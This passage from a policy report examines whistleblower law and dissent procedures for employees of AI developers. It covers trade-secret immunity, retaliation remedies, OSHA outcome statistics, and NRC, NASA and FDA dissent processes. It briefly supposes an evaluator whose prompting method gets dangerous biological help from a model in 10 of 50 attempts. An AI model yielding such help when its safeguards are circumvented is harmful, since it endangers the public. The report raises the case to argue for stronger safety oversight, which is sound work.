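- The person discloses the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.
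- The person includes it in a court filing that the public can't see.
- The person is suing over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation. She may then give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she files any document that contains it under seal and doesn't otherwise disclose it without a court order.

Contractors and consultants have the same immunity. Employers must mention this immunity in any agreement about trade secrets. An employer that leaves it out can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the federal Act from the person who signed the agreement.

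The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, evaluation organisations or the public. An employee who warns an official about a danger that breaks no law has no clear immunity either, so she should ask her lawyer whether the facts also suggest a violation, such as a misleading statement about the model's safety.

Even where the immunity applies, it doesn't forbid dismissal or expressly bar a claim for breach of contract, and it doesn't excuse someone who broke into a system to get the information. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance manager took boxes of company documents and gave them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to throw out the company's trade-secret claim at an early stage because it couldn't yet tell what the documents contained or whether he had used them only to report wrongdoing. An employee may therefore have to spend months in court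 before the immunity helps her.

### Real breach or pretext?

Under *Lawson*, an employee doesn't have to prove that the company's explanation is false, but evidence that it is false still helps her. Such evidence suggests that the warning contributed to the dismissal and makes the same-decision defence less believable.

Timing is usually the easiest evidence to find. If the security team began investigating the evaluator the day after she wrote to the Attorney General, a jury may well suspect a connection. If the team had already found the email when she first raised her concern, the order of events helps the company. But it can be hard to tell from dates alone whether an employer was retaliating or responding to poor performance. PPG, for example, put Lawson on a performance improvement plan in the same spring that he says his supervisor told him to mistint the paint.

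How the company treated other people is often more revealing. Suppose five researchers sent similar logs to university colleagues, and four received a reminder about the rules. The company needs a good reason for dismissing only the fifth, who had objected to the clearance. It might have one if, for instance, hers was the only log that contained working instructions for a pathogen. The employee will probably need a court order to learn about the other four, so this evidence may never come out if the case ends early.

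An employer that dismisses someone for disclosing a document should state in writing at the time which document it was, who received it and which rule the disclosure broke. If the employer's reasons are vague or change, people may suspect that it chose them afterwards. The legal publisher CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) advises developers to document complaints, investigations and remedies because those records become critical in a retaliation case. But if an employer starts keeping detailed records about an employee only after she complains, they may look more like preparation for dismissal than ordinary management. The employee needs her own records too, particularly of when she warned her manager and what he replied.

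Finally, the court will consider what her job allowed. A researcher whose duties include briefing outside testers has a better explanation for sending them a log than someone who has never worked with them. Written permission is the best evidence, especially if it specifies what she may send and through which app. If managers tolerated a practice for months and then cited it as grounds for firing her, she can argue that breaking the rule wasn't the real reason. The company can answer that nobody had permission to send that particular document. If it can show this, its tolerance of other messages won't help her much.

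### What can a successful employee recover?

SB 53 lets a court award legal fees and order a company to stop retaliating, but it has no clause of its own on damages or reinstatement. Kruger cites section 1105 of the Labor Code for the right to damages under the general statute, but that section refers to its own chapter, and the Legislature put SB 53's whistleblower rules in a separate one. A court would probably allow damages anyway, since SB 53 sets a burden of proof for civil actions and adds its remedies to those in other laws. Until a court does, an employee would be wise also to claim wrongful termination in violation of public policy, as Devin Kim did against xAI. That claim can bring punitive damages.

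| | California | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job back | Possible by court order or through the Labor Commissioner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Back pay | Yes, as damages | Yes, with interest | Double, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Other damages | Yes under the general statute; unsettled under SB 53 alone | Yes, but not punitive | Not listed | Compensatory |
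| Legal fees | Court may award them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit | One year for the Labor Commissioner; generally three for a lawsuit | 180 days to complain | Usually six years | 90 days to complain |
| Can a contract force arbitration? | Usually | No | Usually | No |

Arbitration replaces the court with a private decision-maker, and hearings are usually closed to the public. An employee may get her money, but other employees learn nothing about how the law applies to them. This would matter especially for SB 53, which no court has yet interpreted. Federal law generally stops California from banning arbitration agreements.

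California employees can also complain to the state Labor Commissioner's Office, which investigates retaliation and can enforce its findings. In 2020, the California Legislature extended the deadline for these complaints to one year. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, tells employers that before finishing an investigation, the Commissioner can get a court order against a dismissal by showing reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated.

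Covered employees can ask a court for a similar order themselves under SB 53. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would discourage colleagues from reporting, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. This may be the Act's most useful remedy, because an employee who gets her job back within weeks can still take part in the debate about the model. However, a temporary order can't stop the company from dismissing her for unrelated conduct, so the hearing may become an early trial of the alleged leak.

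The US Senate bill would give employees who sue a right to a jury trial. It expressly applies the contributing-factor test to complaints to the department, but its clause on lawsuits, unlike the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, doesn't mention the burden of proof. Courts might apply the same test to lawsuits anyway, but Congress could prevent years of argument by adding a sentence.

Murray's case shows how long a remedy can take. According to the law firm Proskauer, the jury recommended $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm, with nothing for future earnings. Claims Journal (2025) reports that UBS would also have owed $1.77 million towards his legal bills, nearly twice the award. The Second Circuit cancelled all of it in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to intervene almost 14 years after his dismissal.

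### How often do employees succeed?

The best official figures come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates complaints under about two dozen federal whistleblower laws. The table totals its decisions for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. A merit finding means investigators found reasonable cause to believe the employer had retaliated. "Moved to court" means the employee took the case to a federal judge before OSHA finished.

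| Law | Decisions | Merit finding | Settled | Dismissed | Moved to court | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 (1%) | 156 (19%) | 466 (58%) | 89 (11%) | 83 (10%) |
| Aviation | 484 | 13 (3%) | 81 (17%) | 330 (68%) | 0 | 60 (12%) |
| Nuclear | 159 | 2 (1%) | 43 (27%) | 91 (57%) | 6 (4%) | 17 (11%) |
| All laws | 19,003 | 203 (1%) | 4,570 (24%) | 10,808 (57%) | 325 (2%) | 3,097 (16%) |

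How poor these figures look depends on whether settlements count as wins. OSHA found for the employee in only 1% of Sarbanes-Oxley cases, but about 21% ended in either a finding for the employee or a settlement. Leaving out the cases that employees withdrew or took to court raises that to 26%. Of the 114 decisions in fiscal 2023, 2 were findings for the employee and 17 were settlements.

OSHA counts a settlement as a positive outcome, but the figures don't show how much anyone received. One employee might get two years' pay and another a neutral reference. Employers with weak cases have good reason to settle, which leaves fewer strong claims for investigators to uphold. Many dismissed complaints may have been late or not covered by the law, and employees can challenge a dismissal. The statistics therefore don't measure what proportion of employees who suffered retaliation got a remedy.

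PEER's *Inspector General Rips OSHA Whistleblower Program*, a press release from an advocacy group, reports that the Labor Department's own inspector general found in 2010 that 80% of OSHA's whistleblower investigations were inadequate, often because investigators had skipped basic steps such as interviewing witnesses. That finding is old, but the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while annual complaints rose to 3,352.

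In the spring of 2026 the White House proposed moving 38 of those staff to a new civil rights office, which would take over Sarbanes-Oxley and most other whistleblower laws. A former congressional adviser said in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) that cases sent to the smaller office would "rot". The administration said the change would help OSHA focus on workplace safety. If Grassley's bill passes, complaints from employees of AI companies could go to the same office.

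Claims under California law don't appear in OSHA's figures. CalMatters' *As More Californians Allege On-the-Job Violations, Labor Groups Say Bosses Retaliate* said the state rarely takes public action against retaliation. In the case it reported, four workers waited through two years of appeals before a hearing officer ruled that their employer owed them back wages and should rehire them.

### Losses that remedies reach poorly

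Equity is often the largest loss for an AI employee and one of the hardest to recover. Suppose a researcher loses $300,000 in salary and $1 million in shares during the year before judgment. Grassley's bill doubles back pay but doesn't define it, so she could get $600,000 if the court counts only salary, or $2.6 million if it also counts the shares. The court would also have to value shares in a company that may not yet be publicly traded, and decide whether she would have stayed long enough to earn them.

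Employees on work visas have less time. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. Under Grassley's bill, the Labor Department would have 180 days before the employee could sue, which is four months longer than that. Reinstatement years later may mean little to someone who has moved a family abroad. A quick court order under SB 53 could help, but the researcher would need to find a lawyer and apply almost immediately.

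Informal blacklisting is harder to prove than dismissal. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their managers often know each other. A former boss can end an application with a phone call that leaves no record, and the applicant may never learn why she didn't get an interview. Grassley's bill would forbid an employer from blacklisting its former staff. But it defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, so it might not cover a rival company that rejects an applicant because she once warned a regulator.

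## How do other high-risk fields handle dissent after a decision?

An employee who wins a retaliation case may get her job back, but the court won't have decided whether the model is safe to release. Some organisations that manage physical dangers have a separate procedure that lets an expert challenge a safety decision after the organisation has made it, and requires someone in authority to reply. One of the most detailed belongs to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants.

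### The NRC's differing professional opinions

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can object to a draft by filing a non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, they can instead file a differing professional opinion, which is closer to objecting after a safety review has given clearance. Under a directive from the NRC (2023), any employee or contractor can file one except the commissioners, some confidential or policy-making appointees, and lawyers on cases they are handling. The agency doesn't accept anonymous opinions, but a manager can file one for an employee who wants to stay unnamed.

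The directive describes five steps:

1. The employee normally talks to managers first, then explains in writing which position is wrong, how serious the problem is, what could happen if the agency doesn't change course, and what it could do instead.
2. A programme manager screens the opinion and may try to settle it informally. Personal grievances and allegations of misconduct go elsewhere. The manager also turns away issues the agency has already considered, unless there is significant new information.
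3. A panel, normally of three experts, examines the opinion. One member comes from a list the employee can supply. No member should have authority over the employee, and as far as possible none should have helped to form the disputed position. The panel can consult outside specialists, and the employee's motives should play no part in its review.
4. The panel reports to a senior official, normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document. The official doesn't have to follow the panel but must send the employee a written decision, with reasons an independent reader could understand.
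5. An employee who disagrees has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. Contractors can't appeal. The appeal decision is final.

The fourth step is the weak point, because the official who decides may have approved the original position. The panel's report partly makes up for this, since the employee receives a copy and it stays in the case file, leaving a record if the official rejects it. The appeal also helps. The NRC (2002) recommended adding one in an earlier review of the programme, along with measures to reduce fear of retaliation.

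Before starting work, the panel also writes a summary of the issues and asks the employee to agree to it. This step might have helped Ted Eltzroth, the pellet inspector, because his managers may have answered a different question from the one that worried him.

When a case closes, the employee can ask the NRC to publish the file. Managers decide whether to publish it and what to remove. The agency keeps the files for 30 years and lists closed cases on an internal website. Throughout the process, employees must keep doing their assigned work, even work that carries out the decision they oppose. They can prepare their case during working hours, and they keep their separate right to go to the NRC's inspector general or to Congress.

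Under the 2023 directive, the NRC's target was to reach a decision within 135 business days, or about six months, with another 77 allowed for an appeal. In March 2026 the NRC cut the target for the initial decision to 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff now rank each objection by its importance for safety and spend more effort on the serious ones.

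### How often do NRC staff dissent, and what happens to them?

The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, or two to three a year. It had decided 24 of them, and one employee had withdrawn theirs. The figures don't show how many dissenters won, but some did. *Obstruction of Injustice*, a commentary from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors the nuclear industry, describes two panels that agreed with the dissenter. One found that the NRC had improperly dismissed safety concerns at a nuclear plant. The other agreed with a dissenter who thought the agency had been too strict, finding that the agency had penalised the Cooper plant in Nebraska for things that broke no rule.

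Many staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have thought that dissent is bad for a career. The agency's study of retaliation, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), cites a 1994 survey in which only 25% of respondents found the climate for using the dissent procedure favourable. Some called filing an opinion "suicidal to your career". Later surveys had better results, though not on every question.

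| Share of NRC staff who agreed | Earlier survey | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| People can tell the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

In 2015, about 15% of staff said they would not use the formal procedures, and 82% of those gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

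It is harder to establish how often retaliation happened. In 2010 the inspector general confirmed that several employees had received lower performance scores right after filing a non-concurrence, but couldn't show that the filing was the cause. The NRC also surveyed people who had used the procedures, and many believed they had suffered for it. The agency redacted the exact figures because so few had taken part. Utility Dive reported from an unredacted copy that everyone who answered the 2016 survey about differing professional opinions felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* warns that "everyone" could have been a single person.

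In 2014 Senator Ed Markey said that a growing number of NRC whistleblowers had told his staff about systematic retaliation, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). An NRC spokesman replied that not all formal objections end badly. The agency has since created a separate procedure for retaliation claims. The NRC had banned retaliation long before these surveys, so an AI company shouldn't expect a ban alone to reassure its staff.

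### Challenger, Columbia and NASA's formal dissent

NASA's procedure grew out of two disasters in which engineers had warned of danger. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger below 53°F (12°C) because cold could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision had not known of the engineers' original advice or their continued opposition, because the managers who rejected the advice had not passed it on.

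In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit, but managers stopped the request. Columbia broke up during reentry, killing all seven astronauts. The investigation board found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe. An AI company employee who objects after an internal review has cleared a system is in much the same position, because they have to show that the system is unsafe.

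NASA (2013) traces its protection for dissenting opinions and its creation of "technical authorities" to the Columbia investigation. Technical authorities are specialists in engineering, safety or health who don't report to the managers responsible for a project, so a safety engineer has a superior whose main job isn't to keep the project on schedule. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that technical authorities and project managers have separate lines of authority up to the Administrator, the head of the agency, and that a dispute between them rises one level at a time in each line.

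NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges is not in NASA's best interests and is important enough for higher management to review promptly. The dissent can go all the way to the Administrator. *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older NASA training presentation, gives "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" as an example of a disagreement that doesn't qualify. The dissenter must have a sound argument and ask for a review.

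Under NASA's project rules, the two sides of a disagreement normally write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. A higher-level manager then sees the objection as the dissenter would put it, which did not happen before the Challenger launch.

NASA can still go ahead after hearing a dissent. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin heard their arguments and decided to launch. The two officials didn't take the matter further, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery's safe return doesn't settle who was right, since even a flight with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster would usually land safely.

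### A disputed drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar dispute in 2016, when Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease in boys. The main trial had only 12 patients. Ellis Unger, who headed the office that reviewed the drug, thought the manufacturer hadn't shown that it worked, and appealed her decision.

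An internal board reviewed the dispute, mainly to check whether Woodcock had followed the right process and considered Unger's view, although its chair also thought the evidence was too weak. FDA commissioner Robert Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the agency approved the drug in September, about two months after the appeal began. The agency then published the internal memos, so doctors and patients could read both Unger's case against the drug and Woodcock's reasons for approving it.

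The board's narrow task resembles Compliance's role under OpenAI's policy, which is to check whether the right people decided with enough information. However, Unger got a written answer from the head of the agency, and the FDA waited until his appeal was over to issue the approval.

### What do AI companies lack?

NRC and FDA staff work for regulators that don't sell reactors or drugs, whereas an AI developer earns money from the models it clears. A nuclear plant's own engineers are a better comparison for AI employees, and they can take a concern to the NRC, whose technical staff can inspect the plant. No American agency has similar powers over frontier models, and the EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

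A regulator can also lose its independence. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that more than 400 people have left the NRC since Donald Trump returned to office, and that an Energy Department official told colleagues to assume the commission would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". Records of dissent can help outsiders check on such an agency. When the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned the NRC's rewriting of its safety rules in September, it requested records that included non-concurrences. Outsiders can't check on an AI company this way if it keeps no records of dissent.

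AI companies also lack settled safety standards. State inspectors could compare the radiation doses at Eltzroth's plant with a legal limit. No law sets a maximum for how often a model may help someone make a pathogen, so a panel would have to use the company's own framework, which managers can rewrite.

Finally, frontier AI has a short history of accidents. Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of data about how parts fail, while AI reviewers have a handful of incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, mostly involving models that companies have since replaced. But a long record doesn't guarantee good judgement. Shuttle seals had been damaged on flights before Challenger, and foam had hit the shuttle on flights before Columbia, but managers were reassured because those flights had landed safely.

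### What could they adopt?

Suppose the evaluator's prompting method got dangerous biological help from the model in 10 of 50 attempts, and she learns that her company has cleared it anyway. The company could still give her four things despite the gaps above.

The company should give the evaluator a written decision with reasons. Before anyone investigates, they should agree on the question, such as whether her method defeats the safeguards in the version due for release. The answer would show her what to test next if she still disagrees. The company could also use it as evidence against her if she repeated the warning unchanged.

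She also needs a reviewer who didn't make the original decision. A panel of three could include one person from her list and a chair from outside the teams that built and reviewed the model. At OpenAI the chief executive normally makes the final decision on release, so an appeal to anyone more senior has to go to the board. Uninvolved specialists may be hard to find when only a few dozen people have seen the results. The NRC lets its panels bring in experts from national laboratories, and an AI company could similarly use an outside evaluator.

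Access to such an evaluator is also useful to the employee. When she files a dissent, the procedure could automatically approve the kind of contact that now has to go through OpenAI. Apollo or METR could then repeat the 50 attempts and send the result to both sides. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators, so the company would have to promise in writing not to punish her for what she told the evaluator.

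The fourth is a right to go to a named authority after the internal route ends, even if the company has broken no law. This would help people whom SB 53 doesn't cover. The company should not make the internal route compulsory, because several laws let employees go straight to an authority, and the NRC lets its staff do the same.

The company would also have to decide whether a dissent delays the release. Any employee could block a launch if every filing stopped one, but if no filing did, the panel might report after the model was already public. As a compromise, the company could pause the release briefly when the chair finds that the dissenter has specific evidence the reviewers never considered and that the harm would be hard to undo. The evaluator would probably get the pause if nobody had tried her method. A colleague who accepts the company's risk estimate but thinks the risk is too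 high would get a written answer and an appeal, but no delay.

### Objections to wider protection

Companies fear that more protection would lead to more leaks, and each additional person who sees a test result does add some risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces a similar risk, because its dissent case files can contain classified material and details of plant security. It restricts the files to people who need them while a case is open, and checks each file before publishing it. In its study of retaliation, the NRC also warned that employees who are afraid to speak internally may go to Congress, interest groups or the media instead. There don't seem to be figures showing that a dissent procedure reduces leaks, though it does give employees a legitimate place to take their evidence.

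Another worry is that mistaken objections will take up time reviewers could spend on other work. At the NRC, however, a staff of a few thousand uses the two formal dissent procedures about ten times a year or less, though fear may partly explain the low number. AI companies might receive more objections, since hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the letter calling for slower development. But a general call to slow down wouldn't qualify under rules like the NRC's, which require the dissenter to identify a particular decision and explain what is wrong with it.

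The NRC's experience gives more support to the complaint that dissent slows decisions. Mike King, its executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the agency had been "pretty slow" and that many of the disputes mattered little for safety. A six-month procedure would be useless at an AI company that can release a model within weeks of finding a new danger. The NRC tried its faster process on two non-concurrences and finished them in an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past. It plans to free reviewers from other work until they finish. Two cases don't show that quick reviews are thorough, and the old rules gave a panel 75 business days just to write its report. But repeating 50 prompts and having biologists check the answers could plausibly fit into two or three weeks.

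Protection might also make colleagues less candid. If any message could end up in a dissent file, reviewers may stop writing down their doubts, which would make the reviews worse. The NRC tries to limit this by asking dissenters to leave out names and avoid personal criticism. In its surveys, the share of staff who felt safe speaking up rose from 45% to 77% while its formal procedure was available, so such a procedure can coexist with growing openness. The surveys don't show that the procedure caused the rise, and the figure had barely moved since 2009. Fear of punishment, which protection is meant to address, also makes people less candid.

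An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a safety objection to make the dismissal look like retaliation. This probably happens sometimes, though the NRC's reviews don't measure how often. The agency's rules let a supervisor continue with an unrelated personnel action after an employee files an objection. In court, the same-decision defence lets an employer argue that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, and the argument is stronger if a manager recorded the poor work before the objection.
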